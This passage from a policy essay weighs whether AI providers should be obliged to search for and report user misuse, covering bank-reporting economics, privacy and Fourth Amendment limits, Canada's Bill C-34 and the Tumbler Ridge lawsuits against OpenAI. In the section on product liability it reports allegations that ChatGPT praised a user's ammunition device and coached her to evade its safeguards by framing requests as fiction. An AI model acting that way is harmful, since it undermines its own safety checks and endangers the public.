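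OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). That is far fewer than the number of users a screen might flag on a service of ChatGPT's size. The company gave no breakdown, so outsiders can't tell how many of the people it referred were dangerous.

### Whether the banks' reports got worse

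American figures up to 2004 fit Takáts's model. FinCEN's fines for failing to report rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. But money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005 FinCEN worried that banks were filing reports to avoid trouble, whether or not they suspected anything.

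These trends don't prove that the extra reports caused the decline. For example, investigators may have shifted their attention to terrorism cases after 2001. The prosecution figures also cover only cases in which laundering was the most serious charge, so they omit cases in which a report helped convict someone of drug dealing. This makes them a poor measure of the share of reports that investigators used.

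Evidence from Italy, however, points the other way. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, compared changes in reporting at inspected banks and at others. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially if the authorities followed up with an intervention, and the increase wasn't limited to poor reports. This may be because inspectors can examine how a bank decides what to report, while a fine for a missed case depends only on how the case turned out. If so, a duty-based penalty would suit AI providers better than a penalty for each miss.

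Concern about excessive reporting has nevertheless persisted. Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022) still called it a crucial shortcoming that any anti-money-laundering system has to address.

### Reports that become useful later

Defenders of large reporting volumes can object that investigators don't have to read every report when it arrives, because they can search the reports later, once they have a name or an account number. Each extra report makes the others less informative in Takáts's model because the government learns only that a report exists. If investigators can search the contents, 100,000 reports about other people don't make it harder to find those that mention a particular card number.

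In the gold-trading ring, for example, a provider might report four bank cards that pay for thirty accounts, with no clear evidence of fraud, and the police might reasonably ignore the report. Three months later, a victim's bank connects one of those cards to a stolen transfer. A detective who searches for the card number now finds the provider, the other three cards and all thirty accounts.

Fraud leaves card numbers and victims who complain, so in fraud cases this is a good argument for accepting more reports than anyone can read. It is much weaker for planned violence, because a report found after the attack comes too late to prevent it. The database would also hold the names of many innocent people, which is a harm even if nobody ever looks them up.

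### Making false alarms cost something

Takáts suggests charging banks a fee for every report. In the bank example, a $100 fee would raise the lowest useful fine from $16,000 to about $40,000 and the highest from $357,000 to about $2.1 million. This much wider range would make it easier for the regulator to set a useful fine, since it has to guess most of the numbers. The government could return the money to the industry as a whole, so that banks paid for excessive reports without paying more on average.

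A flat fee is also easier to run than a penalty for false alarms, because nobody has to decide which reports were false. That would be hard to decide, since the police seldom learn that a person they did not investigate was harmless. For AI providers, though, a fee would be awkward in emergencies, and few legislators would want to defend charging a company for a warning about a school shooting. Takáts also suggests smaller fines and a safe harbor that protects banks with good reporting records from fines for a time. Neither involves charging for reports.

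Another option is to require providers to offer appeals. Anthropic already lets banned users request a review through a form, according to its *Safeguards warnings and appeals*. At 15 minutes each, the 398,000 appeals from early 2026 would take almost 60 people a year to decide. Published reversal rates give outsiders rare evidence of errors, but a provider could improve its rate by rejecting more appeals, so someone independent would have to check a sample. Appeals don't help people who don't know they were flagged, and they come too late for people the police have already visited.

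A regulator could score providers on precision, the share of flags that are correct, as well as on misses. Precision is fairly easy to check because an inspector can examine a random sample of 1,000 flags. It can't be the only measure, since a provider that reported just its ten most obvious cases would score 100%.

Precision also depends on the base rate, which is the share of users who are planning violence. If only 100 of the 100 million users were planning violence, the same screen and reviewers would leave 81 planners and about 1,000 harmless users flagged. Precision would fall from 45% to about 7%, and a regulator with a fixed precision standard would punish the provider because fewer of its users were planning violence. A cap on the share of harmless users that a provider flags, like the one Anthropic's researchers set for their classifiers, avoids this problem because it doesn't depend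 on the base rate.

Misses are much harder to measure. In the original example, the screen leaves 100 planners among 99.9 million unflagged accounts, or about one in a million. An inspector who examined a random 10,000 of those accounts would have a 1% chance of finding even one planner.

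## Privacy and the legal limits on ordering companies to search

Searching for misuse affects every user, not only the person harmed by a false alarm, because a provider can't find the gold-trading ring without keeping and scanning the conversations of people it will never suspect. License penalties also raise a constitutional problem in the United States, where a court may accept evidence from a search that a company chose to make but exclude the same evidence if the government ordered the search.

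### What a search requires

A translated sentence about an activation fee reveals little until it appears in forty conversations, so the provider has to keep earlier conversations long enough to compare them. It also has to run classifiers over everyone's conversations. To link the ring's thirty accounts, it must store and compare card numbers, devices and internet addresses, including those of honest users. Keeping the twelve members from signing up again may require identity checks, which would end anonymous use for everyone. Employees also have to read some of the conversations, including many by innocent people.

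Storing conversations is cheap. If a provider handles 2 billion exchanges a day and each contains 5 kilobytes of text, 30 days of conversations fill 300 terabytes, which costs $6,000 a month at $20 per terabyte. Scanning them costs more, because classifiers need computing power. The 2025 version of Anthropic's weapons classifiers added about 24% to the computing needed to run the model, and the two-stage 2026 version adds much less.

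The greater drawback of storing conversations to catch fraudsters is that hackers can steal them and litigants can demand them. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and affairs. In 2025 a federal court ordered OpenAI to preserve even chats that users had deleted, because The New York Times and other publishers wanted evidence for their copyright lawsuits.

### Searching with less data

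The simplest way to protect privacy is to delete conversations quickly. Suppose the ring starts writing to a victim on March 1, receives her savings on May 10, and the police identify the AI provider on June 8. If the provider deletes everything after 30 days, its oldest record dates from May 9. It has lost ten weeks of courtship messages and most of the evidence of who wrote them. A provider that learns a new warning sign also can't search for it in conversations it has already deleted.

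A provider can keep suspicious conversations longer than others. In 2025, Anthropic's policy allowed it to keep conversations flagged by its classifiers for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. This preserves evidence about a user who asks how to grow a pathogen, because a single exchange can trigger the flag. It is much less useful against the ring, whose messages look harmless individually.

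Automated summaries let providers look for misuse across many users without staff reading most of the conversations. Anthropic described such a system, Clio, in December 2024. A model writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out names and other private details. Software then groups similar descriptions, and staff see only groups that contain enough different users. These groups can reveal a network of accounts that all produce the same spam.

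The minimum group size protects privacy, but it also hides anyone who acts alone, such as a person planning an attack. With a minimum of 50 accounts, the ring's thirty accounts would also disappear, or merge into a large harmless group with a label like "translating business messages". The provider could lower the minimum, or let investigators open the accounts behind an odd-looking group. Employees would then read conversations again, though far fewer than in an ordinary investigation.

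### Business customers whose data the provider does not keep

Law firms, banks and hospitals often want contracts that bar the provider from keeping their conversations. The provider can still run a classifier on each exchange as it happens and block the dangerous ones, but investigators can't later read the conversations it flags.

Criminals value this arrangement for the same reason. The platform that asked Claude for help with the chikungunya grant application used a service that kept no record of the content. A provider that insists on keeping data, as Anthropic did for 30 days with Fable 5, may lose customers to a competitor with looser retention rules. If licenses required every provider to keep data, customers couldn't switch providers to avoid it, though they could still run an open-weight model themselves.

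Business customers also stand between the provider and the people who use the model. One account may carry requests from 100,000 users of a shopping app, and the provider may see none of their names or payment cards. The provider could require the customer to search, since the customer knows its own users. This works when the customer is honest, but it would have failed with the Chinese studio that ran thousands of fake dating personas, because the studio itself was committing the fraud.

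### When a company searches for the government

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and courts enforce it mainly by excluding evidence that the government obtained illegally. It restricts only the government and those who act on its behalf. If a provider searches its own service for its own reasons and gives what it finds to the police, the user generally can't object that the search lacked a warrant.

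The law treats a company's search differently if the government requires it. In 1989 the Supreme Court considered federal rules that required railroads to test their crews for drugs and alcohol after serious accidents. The railroads were private companies, but the Court held that the Fourth Amendment applied to the tests because the government had compelled them. The Court held the same for other tests that the rules authorized but did not require, because the government had strongly encouraged them.

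If the law orders an AI provider to search users' conversations for crime, the provider is arguably acting as the government's agent, so its search counts as a government search. A government search of private conversations normally needs a warrant based on evidence about a particular person, and nobody has such evidence about each of 100 million users. A court could then exclude the conversations that the search turned up, along with any evidence the police found because of them, and in the worst case the members of a criminal ring that the provider detected would go free.

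Some of these steps are open to dispute. The Court upheld the railroad tests because they served safety rather than ordinary policing. But in 2001 it rejected a public hospital's program that tested pregnant patients for cocaine without their consent and gave the results to the police. A duty to detect misuse and report it to the police looks more like the hospital's program than the railroad tests.

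How much privacy a chatbot user can expect is also uncertain. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that bank customers have no protected privacy in the bank's records of their transactions, which helps explain why the government can require banks to report suspicious transactions. A federal appeals court held in 2010 that the Fourth Amendment does protect the contents of email. A chatbot conversation resembles a bank record because the company is a party to it, but people confide in a chatbot much as they do in letters to a friend.

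### The law that requires reports but not searches

Congress avoided most of this problem in the law on child sexual abuse material, 18 U.S.C. 2258A. Online providers must report such material to NCMEC's CyberTipline when they learn of it. The section does not require them to monitor their users or the content of communications, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Fourth Amendment and the Internet* likewise explains that they have no duty to look for the material.

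The maximum fine for a first knowing and willful failure to report was $150,000 in the U.S. Code (2022). For a provider with at least 100 million monthly users, it is now $850,000, rising to $1 million for a repeated failure. A provider that never searches has little to report, so it has little to fear from these fines. The reporting condition in British betting licenses has the same weakness.

Yet OpenAI's reports rose from 947 in the first half of 2024 to 75,027 in the first half of 2025 and 126,597 in the first half of 2026. In the last of these periods, governments sent OpenAI only 146 requests for the content of users' accounts, or about one for every 867 reports. OpenAI gained many users over those two years, and more of them could upload images, so the figures don't measure how much harder it searched. But the law didn't require OpenAI to search, so a legal duty can't explain the 79-fold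 increase in the first year. Congress did raise the fines in 2024, which may have made companies more careful to report what they found.

Courts have relied on the voluntary nature of these searches. Phoebus (2026), in *NCMEC CyberTipline Reports and the Fourth Amendment*, an outline for defense lawyers, lists appeals court rulings that sharing the government's interest in eliminating the material does not by itself make companies including Google, Microsoft, AOL and Yahoo government agents. A license penalty is meant for providers that lack enough interest of their own. If the penalty got them to search, the searches would be less voluntary, which would weaken the basis for using the evidence in court.

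### What the Ackerman case decided

AOL, an email company, compared attachments with digital fingerprints of known abuse images. Its software matched one of four attachments in an email from Walter Ackerman. AOL's staff did not open any of the attachments. Courthouse News reports that NCMEC opened the email and all four attachments.

In the Tenth Circuit's *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), Judge Neil Gorsuch, now on the Supreme Court, held that NCMEC was a government entity or at least a government agent, and that it had searched further than AOL. This mattered because the government may usually repeat a search that a private company has already done, but needs a warrant or an exception to go beyond it.

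The Tenth Circuit's ruling concerned NCMEC, which has legal duties and powers that AOL lacked, and did not hold that AOL was the government's agent. Whether a provider's employees have read a file affects what the police can do next without a warrant. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched email attachments that no Google employee had opened. The Ninth Circuit held that a government agent who viewed them without a warrant had gone beyond Google's search.

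Other appeals courts have been more lenient where a digital fingerprint matches, because a match makes it almost certain that the file is a known image. A classifier's judgment that a conversation is probably fraudulent doesn't provide that certainty. If a provider protects privacy by having no person review flagged conversations, the police may therefore need a warrant to read them. Gorsuch thought warrants would be easy to get in cases like Ackerman's, but a judge would have more reason to grant one if there were a 45% chance that a user is planning violence than if there were a 1% chance.

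Courts also exclude evidence less automatically than the doctrine suggests. Ackerman's conviction stood in the end because the courts found that NCMEC had acted in good faith. Midpage's *United States v. Ackerman* cites an earlier Massachusetts case in which the judge also considered NCMEC a government agent but admitted the evidence. The Fourth Circuit found that a search following a tip from Google was illegal, but let prosecutors use evidence that surfaced months later through other events. Courts may also admit evidence that officials gathered while reasonably relying on a law that was later struck down. A ruling that mandatory AI searches are unconstitutional might therefore help later defendants but not the first ones caught.

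### Whether a license condition would cross the line

A license by itself doesn't make a company a government agent. The Ackerman opinion cites an earlier case, *United States v. Poe*, which distinguished licensing bounty hunters from making them government agents for a particular search. The wording of the license condition would therefore matter a great deal.

| License condition | Closest comparison | Risk that a court excludes the evidence |
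|---|---|---|
| Report misuse that you find | Child-abuse reporting law | Low |
| Run an adequate detection program of your own design | Between the bounty hunters and the railroads | Uncertain |
| Scan every conversation for listed crimes | Railroad drug tests | High |
| Scan every conversation and send matches to the police | Hospital drug tests | Highest |

The duty-based penalty that economists favor falls into the second row. A provider could argue that it had chosen its own methods and would have searched anyway to protect its service. A defendant would answer that the regulator could shut the provider down for searching too little. The more precisely the regulator defined an adequate search, the stronger the defendant's argument would be. Vague conditions would be safer in court, but vague standards are hard for firms to follow and for inspectors to enforce.

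Park (2025) raises the same problem for the Cooper Davis Act, a proposed American law that would require online companies to report certain drug crimes. Park asks whether even a reporting duty could turn providers into government agents, so the risk in the first row is low but not zero.

The deal that ended the suspension of Fable 5 might already test the boundary between voluntary and compelled searches. If Anthropic reported a hacker after making its promises to the commerce secretary, the hacker could argue that the company had searched under threat. Anthropic could reply that it had been publishing cases from its own investigations since 2025, long before the order.

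These limits matter mainly for prosecutions of people in the United States. Many of the spies and scammers in the companies' threat reports are foreigners abroad with no ties to the country, who can rarely invoke the Fourth Amendment. Excluding evidence from a trial also does not restore a banned account. A mandate meant only to make providers find and ban misuse would therefore not let criminals go free, though a court could still block it as unconstitutional.

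A regulator could lower the risk by separating the protection of users and the public from criminal investigation. It could require a search for the first purpose, let the provider decide how to do it, and leave the police to get a warrant before they read anything. Getting a warrant would take some time, but an exception for emergencies already exists.

### European rules on monitoring and data protection

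The EU's Digital Services Act forbids imposing a general obligation on "intermediary services" to monitor the information they transmit or store, or to look actively for signs of illegal activity. These services include hosting, which means storing information that users provide, as a social network does. A chatbot provider stores what users type, but its model also writes the answers, so it isn't clear that the whole service counts as hosting.

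OpenAI publishes transparency reports under the Act, which suggests it accepts that the Act covers at least some of its services. The ban on general monitoring protects ordinary chatbot conversations only if the Act covers them. In that case, the provider must also tell the authorities when it becomes aware of information that suggests a crime threatening someone's life or safety. As in the American law on child abuse, the provider must report what it knows about but has no general duty to search for it.

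Europe's separate rules on the confidentiality of communications mostly concern messages between people, so they probably don't cover a person's conversation with a model. They would cover the ring's messages to its victims on a messaging app.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to chatbots because conversations contain personal data. A provider needs a legal ground for scanning them, may not collect or keep more data than it needs, and generally may not let software alone make decisions that seriously affect someone. A common ground is the company's legitimate interest, such as keeping abuse off its service. In a 2023 case about Meta, however, the EU's Court of Justice held that a private company cannot in principle use this ground to share data with the police to fight crime, because that is unrelated to its business. A legal obligation to share the data can justify such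 sharing.

An official order to search therefore endangers the evidence in the United States, but in Europe it may give the provider the legal ground it lacked. The European order would still have to be proportionate. The Court has repeatedly ruled against laws that made phone and internet companies keep data about everyone, so a license condition that required providers to keep all conversations for years would probably meet the same objection.

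### Canada's Bill C-34

Canada is debating these questions through Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act. The government introduced it in June 2026, after a ChatGPT user whom OpenAI had flagged but not reported carried out a mass shooting. The bill would create a Digital Safety Commission to regulate large social media and chatbot services. On December 5, it was still before a House of Commons committee, with one day of public testimony left and amendments due in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The government has a majority, so it will decide which amendments pass.

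Canada's *Bill C-34* (House of Commons, 2026) would require the Commission to publish advisory guidelines on when a service "should" notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. The guidelines would cover content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. Chatbot companies would also have to tell the Commission what criteria they use for notifying the police, "if any", and how many notifications they made. Under this wording, a company that has no criteria and made no notifications could meet this requirement by saying so.

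The bill also states that nothing in it requires a company to search proactively for harmful content, except that regulations may require technology to block uploads of child sexual abuse material. Its definition of harmful content has seven parts, including incitement to violence and terrorism, but it omits fraud and so would not cover the gold-trading ring.

Another clause, however, requires the chatbot to immediately interrupt the conversation if a user expresses an intention to commit an act that could kill or seriously hurt someone, and to direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. In *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an Epoch Times article, Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms argues that companies will have to monitor everything to find such conversations.

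Software would have to examine every message, but a model already processes every message to answer it. The model could show a helpline number without storing a flag or alerting an employee. That would be a kind of refusal, and it need not lead to an investigation.

Neilson also predicts that unclear duties and large fines will push companies to send false positives to the police. The fine for a violation could be up to C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater, and each day would count as a separate violation. For a company with C$30 billion in revenue, 3% is C$900 million. The fine for defying the Commission's orders could be up to 5% of global revenue.

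As the bill stands, these fines would not apply to a failure to notify the police, because the bill does not require companies to notify them. A company that had taken proper care would also have a defense. Neilson's prediction is still plausible. The bill sets no penalty for notifying the police about a harmless user, and a company that reported zero notifications would look negligent after the next attack. The Commission could also make regulations about users who express violent intentions, which might turn its advice into a requirement.

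Supporters answer that without regulation, companies monitor users on their own terms. Taylor Owen, a member of the government's expert group, said that monitoring is "already happening" and that the public doesn't know how or by whom (Osman, 2026, *The push to regulate chatbots after Tumbler Ridge is raising privacy fears*). The bill would require companies to disclose some of this. The Government of Canada argues in *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* that voluntary action has not kept pace with online harms. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who founded an AI safety group, called the bill an important first step but said its effectiveness depends on the details (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Feds' AI bill good 'first step' but safety advocates say more work*).

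Privacy advocates disagree about the remedy. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor, told Osman that the law should cover chatbots but that the government must define the threshold for police reports very narrowly. Michelle Rempel Garner, a Conservative member of parliament, has proposed that a judge decide when anyone may get access to personal information. Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario, doubts that legislation will help, because she thinks governments always find a reason to need the data.

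Chatbot users would also get less protection than social media users in one respect, because the bill exempts private messaging features on social media from its duties but has no such exemption for chatbot conversations, which many people consider private. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) lists the right against unreasonable search among the rights the bill engages, which means the right is relevant, not that the bill violates it.

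A companion bill, C-36, might discourage companies from reporting too much. According to privacylawyer.ca, the bill would have the Commission enforce private-sector privacy law as well. The same regulator could then penalize a company both for weak safeguards and for careless disclosure.

Much of the dispute concerns rules that do not exist yet. Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026), a law firm's summary, counts more than 30 areas in which the Commission could make regulations. Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, cites a Conservative member's statement that the government estimates the Commission would need 12 to 18 months or more before it could issue regulations or guidance. Until then, chatbot companies would keep setting their own thresholds for calling the police.

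## Liability for what a company knew: the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

In June 2025 OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user whom its systems had flagged over gun violence, but did not tell the police. Eight months later she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, in northern British Columbia. Families, survivors and the province are suing OpenAI, largely because it knew about her and did not report her. A company that had never screened its users would not have known about her. The suits therefore test the second premise, that a company should be penalized for failing to look for misuse, not for what it finds.

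### What OpenAI admits and what it disputes

OpenAI has said that it banned Jesse Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025, and that she opened a second one and kept using ChatGPT. On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, injured around two dozen other people, and shot herself. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports that OpenAI says it learned of the second account only after the attack.

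OpenAI's policy at the time set a high bar for calling the police. As Gizmodo described it, reviewers could report a user they judged to be an imminent threat to others. In the spring, Altman wrote to the people of Tumbler Ridge that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. The apology is not an admission that the law required a call, and a British Columbia statute prevents courts from treating an apology as proof of fault.

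The two sides disagree about how OpenAI made the decision. According to the complaints, its investigators concluded that the conversations "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). The September complaints also allege that Chris Lehane's global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled the investigators. One complaint alleges that Lehane or someone under him made the decision and that Altman ratified it, but only "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for what they believe but can't yet prove.

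Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the decision. Kwon said that the investigators report to him and that politics and public relations play no part in such decisions. In the statements Bond quotes, Kwon doesn't say whether the investigators had recommended a call.

In either version of events, OpenAI detected the first account when a system flagged it, and employees reviewed it and banned the user. OpenAI then failed to report her or notice that she had come back, although its current policy says it takes steps to detect banned users who open new accounts. OpenAI's work in June 2025 might have largely satisfied a license condition that required only a detection program.

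### The lawsuits so far

The law firm Edelson PC (2026) filed seven suits against OpenAI and Altman in a federal court in California on April 29. They include claims of negligence, wrongful death, aiding and abetting, and product liability. On September 2, thirty more people who were at the shooting, including students, teachers and a principal, also sued. That brought the total to 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*.

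British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said OpenAI was to blame for the new lawsuits because it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*). The province filed its own suit on September 21, asserting that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to give the province the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*).

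OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the victims' suits, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) quotes the company's argument that the case involves the province's police, mental health care, gun regulation and schools. A dismissal on this ground would not decide whether OpenAI did anything wrong, and the families could presumably sue again in Canada, though they might recover much less there. Canada's Supreme Court capped damages for pain and suffering at C$100,000 in 1978, a limit that has since risen with inflation to over C$400,000, while California has no general cap. News reports up to December 5 mention no ruling on the motions.

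On December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered that the chat logs be released on December 8, except for passages about weapons and explosives. OpenAI had sought to keep the logs secret, citing the RCMP's investigation, the province's privacy law and the Stored Communications Act, an American law that restricts the disclosure of users' messages. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that Corley found OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT.

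### Duty, breach and cause

To win on negligence, the plaintiffs must prove that OpenAI had a duty to protect them, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that a warning would have prevented the harm.

Duty may be the hardest of these to prove. American and Canadian courts generally don't require anyone to protect strangers from a third person, even if it would take only a phone call. One exception is when the defendant has a special relationship with the dangerous person or the victim. Another is when the defendant starts protecting others and does it carelessly, though usually only if that increased the danger or people relied on the protection. The plaintiffs could argue that OpenAI started protecting others when it screened for violence. But probably nobody in Tumbler Ridge relied on that screening, and the ban probably didn't make Van Rootselaar more dangerous.

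To decide whether OpenAI breached its duty of care, a jury would ask what a reasonable company would have done with what OpenAI knew in June 2025. Jurors would probably hear much more about the one flagged user who went on to kill than about users who wrote similar things and hurt nobody. The plaintiffs' case would be much stronger if they could prove that OpenAI's own investigators wanted to call the police, because the company would have ignored its own experts.

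The plaintiffs must also show that a call to the police would more likely than not have prevented the attack. Suppose there was a 90% chance that the police would have visited the attacker, a 70% chance that the visit would have led to treatment or the loss of her access to guns, and a 70% chance that this would still have prevented an attack eight months later. The combined chance is 44%, so the plaintiffs would lose even though each step was likely. At 80% for each step, the combined chance is 51% and they would win. Canadian police can seize guns from people who endanger others, in urgent cases without a warrant, so they could have done more than talk to her. But the province's claim about one telephone call still depends on what the police would have done, and OpenAI can question them about that.

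### The therapist's duty to protect

In the best-known precedent for a duty to warn, an institution also knew of a threat. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman. The campus police detained him at the psychologist's request but released him because he seemed rational, and the psychologist's superior ordered no further action. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and about two months later Poddar killed her.

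In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who determines that a patient presents a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The duty also applies if the therapist *should* have determined this by the standards of the profession, so a therapist can't avoid it by being careless.

California later limited the duty. In 1980 its Supreme Court refused to hold a county liable for releasing a young offender who had threatened to kill an unspecified child in his neighborhood and then killed one. The court reasoned that he had not threatened an identifiable victim whom the county could have warned. Under a 1985 statute, therapists could be liable for failing to warn or protect only if a patient had told them of a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

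An AI provider is further from the dangerous person than a therapist is. OpenAI's reviewers had never met Van Rootselaar and had no diagnosis, and they review flagged conversations from a service with an enormous number of users. The plaintiffs can answer that she told ChatGPT about her mental health, much as a patient would, and Corley's order says she identified herself to ChatGPT as a minor struggling with mental health issues. Whether OpenAI could have identified the victims depends on what she wrote before the ban. If she named her school, the threat was much more specific than the one in the 1980 case. If she wrote only about shootings in general, even a therapist might not have been liable under California law.

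The precedent also gives some reason to doubt that a duty to warn saves lives. The economist Griffin Edwards estimated in 2014 that US state laws imposing a mandatory duty to warn increased homicides by about 5%. This could be because patients stop confiding in therapists who might report them, or because therapists avoid dangerous patients. Edwards's result is a single estimate, and states that passed such laws may have differed in other ways. Still, therapists who turn away dangerous patients limit their liability much as an AI provider does by choosing not to screen for misuse.

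### How a flag becomes evidence

A provider that does not screen conversations may still store those of a user who later kills someone, and plaintiffs can obtain them. But it will have no flag, no reviewer's notes and no rejected recommendation to call the police. If the plaintiffs' account is right, OpenAI has all three, and they are its most damaging records.

What OpenAI knew matters most to the claim of aiding and abetting. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court rejected a claim that social media companies had aided a terrorist attack. The companies knew in general that terrorists used their services, but the plaintiffs had not shown a close enough connection between the companies and the attack. OpenAI had flagged the person who later carried out the shooting, so its lawyers can't argue that it knew only in general about misuse. They can still argue that banning her was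 the opposite of helping.

Arlen's general result, that liability can discourage a firm from searching, assumes that the search exposes wrongs the authorities would otherwise miss. The authorities learn of a school shooting whether or not the company searches, so the search instead changes how blameworthy the company looks afterward.

Suppose ten users of a model are each 10% likely to carry out an attack, and each attack leads to a claim for $100 million. If the provider doesn't screen, victims win 5% of the time. If it screens, it flags nine of the ten, and the police stop everyone it reports. Victims then win half the time if the provider flagged the attacker but didn't report them, and 5% of the time if it missed the attacker.

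| Provider's policy | Expected attacks | Expected damages |
|---|---|---|
| No screening | 1.0 | $5 million |
| Screens, reports five of the nine flagged users | 0.5 | $20.5 million |
| Screens, reports all nine | 0.1 | $0.5 million |

The provider in the second row has halved attacks but pays four times as much as one that did nothing. It can lower its bill by reporting everyone it flags or by ending its screening. Reporting everyone looks better in the table, but the table leaves out the cost of employing reviewers and the harmless users the provider would also report.

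Online services faced a similar problem in the 1990s. A federal court held that CompuServe, which did not screen its forums, was not liable for a libelous publication on one of them. In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy could be liable for a user's post, partly because it did screen its message boards. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which stops courts from treating online services as the publishers of what their users post and protects them when they remove offensive material.

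Section 230 probably doesn't protect OpenAI from liability for what it knew. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit let a woman sue a modeling website for failing to warn her about two men who were allegedly using it, with the site's knowledge, to find women to rape. The court reasoned that Section 230 didn't bar the claim because a warning would not have required the site to remove or monitor anything. It did not decide whether the site had a duty to warn her. The site had allegedly learned of the men from an outside source, so a company that never screens for misuse could still face liability for what others tell it.

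### Whether not looking is negligent

A court could find a company negligent for failing to look for misuse. The duty in *Tarasoff* extends to dangers a therapist should have recognized, and courts don't have to accept an industry's usual practice as reasonable. In 1932, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable after a storm because their boats had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tugs didn't carry radios. A court could similarly hold a chatbot company liable for not screening for violence, and could do so more easily because OpenAI and Anthropic already screen their users.

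In the example, the provider that screens and reports five users expects to pay less than one that doesn't screen only if victims of an unscreened user win more than 22% of the time. At 30%, the provider that doesn't screen expects to pay $30 million, and the one that does expects to pay $23 million.

Victims probably would not win so often. Before asking whether a company looked carefully enough, a court must find that it had a duty to the victims, and courts have been reluctant to require companies to monitor their customers to protect strangers. The tug owners, by contrast, already had a duty to the owners of the cargo they were towing. Deliberate ignorance can count as knowledge in some areas of law, but usually only if the defendant strongly suspected the truth and took steps to avoid confirming it. A start-up that never hired investigators could argue that it couldn't afford them.

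If a licensing statute required every provider to run an adequate search, victims would no longer depend on a judge to create that duty. American courts often treat breaking a safety law as evidence of negligence, or even proof. A duty-based condition might therefore make liability more effective by raising the damages that a company expects to pay if it doesn't search.

### Claims about the model's answers

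The other reply is that the product liability claims could succeed if ChatGPT was defectively designed, even if nobody at OpenAI had seen the account. Corley called ChatGPT's responses, including its alleged responses to requests for violent sexual fantasies, "a central issue in these cases". The magazine Mother Jones reported that the model called an ammunition device Van Rootselaar had made "super cute" and told her how to get around its safeguards by presenting scenarios as fiction.

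The plaintiffs in *Lyons v. OpenAI*, a case over a man who killed his mother and himself, similarly allege that OpenAI knowingly bypassed safety measures before releasing a model. The court has denied a motion to dismiss at least in part, according to Hagens Berman, the plaintiffs' law firm. The ruling lets the case continue but doesn't establish that the model was defective.

Design claims reduce the advantage of not looking for misuse, because a provider without investigators can lose such a case too. But they mostly encourage the provider to change the model's answers. The provider could train the model to refuse, or to end violent conversations, without investigating the user. A user who has already decided to attack could then go elsewhere without anyone telling the police. Design claims would also do little about the gold-trading ring, because a model that translates a business message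 correctly has no obvious defect.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's current threshold for calling the police is an imminent and credible risk to others. This sounds close to the old threshold, but the company has become more flexible about the evidence it requires. In its April 28 post, OpenAI explained that a user may pose such a risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. It has said it would have reported Van Rootselaar's messages under its revised rules.

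On October 30, OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026, a little more than two a day. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI gave no baseline. The new rules may have changed a great deal or only a little, depending on whether it made, say, 20 referrals or 180 in the same quarter of 2025.

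OpenAI sends NCMEC roughly 300 times as many reports of child sexual abuse material per quarter as it makes about planned violence. The law requires the abuse reports, while OpenAI decides when to report planned violence. The two problems also differ in how common they are and how easily software can recognize them, so the ratio doesn't measure OpenAI's effort on either problem.

The October post also announced changes to the model. According to Bot Mutiny, ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking, and will answer more cautiously after warning signs in recent chats. It will also be able to end chats in which a user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several such chats (Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026)). *ChatGPT teen safety*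 (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027. If each edition includes referral counts, outsiders will at least be able to follow the trend.

Anthropic's published cases are harder to compare because neither its account of the chikungunya project nor its NCMEC total includes the number of people it has referred to the police for planning violence.

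### Lawsuits, publicity or expected laws

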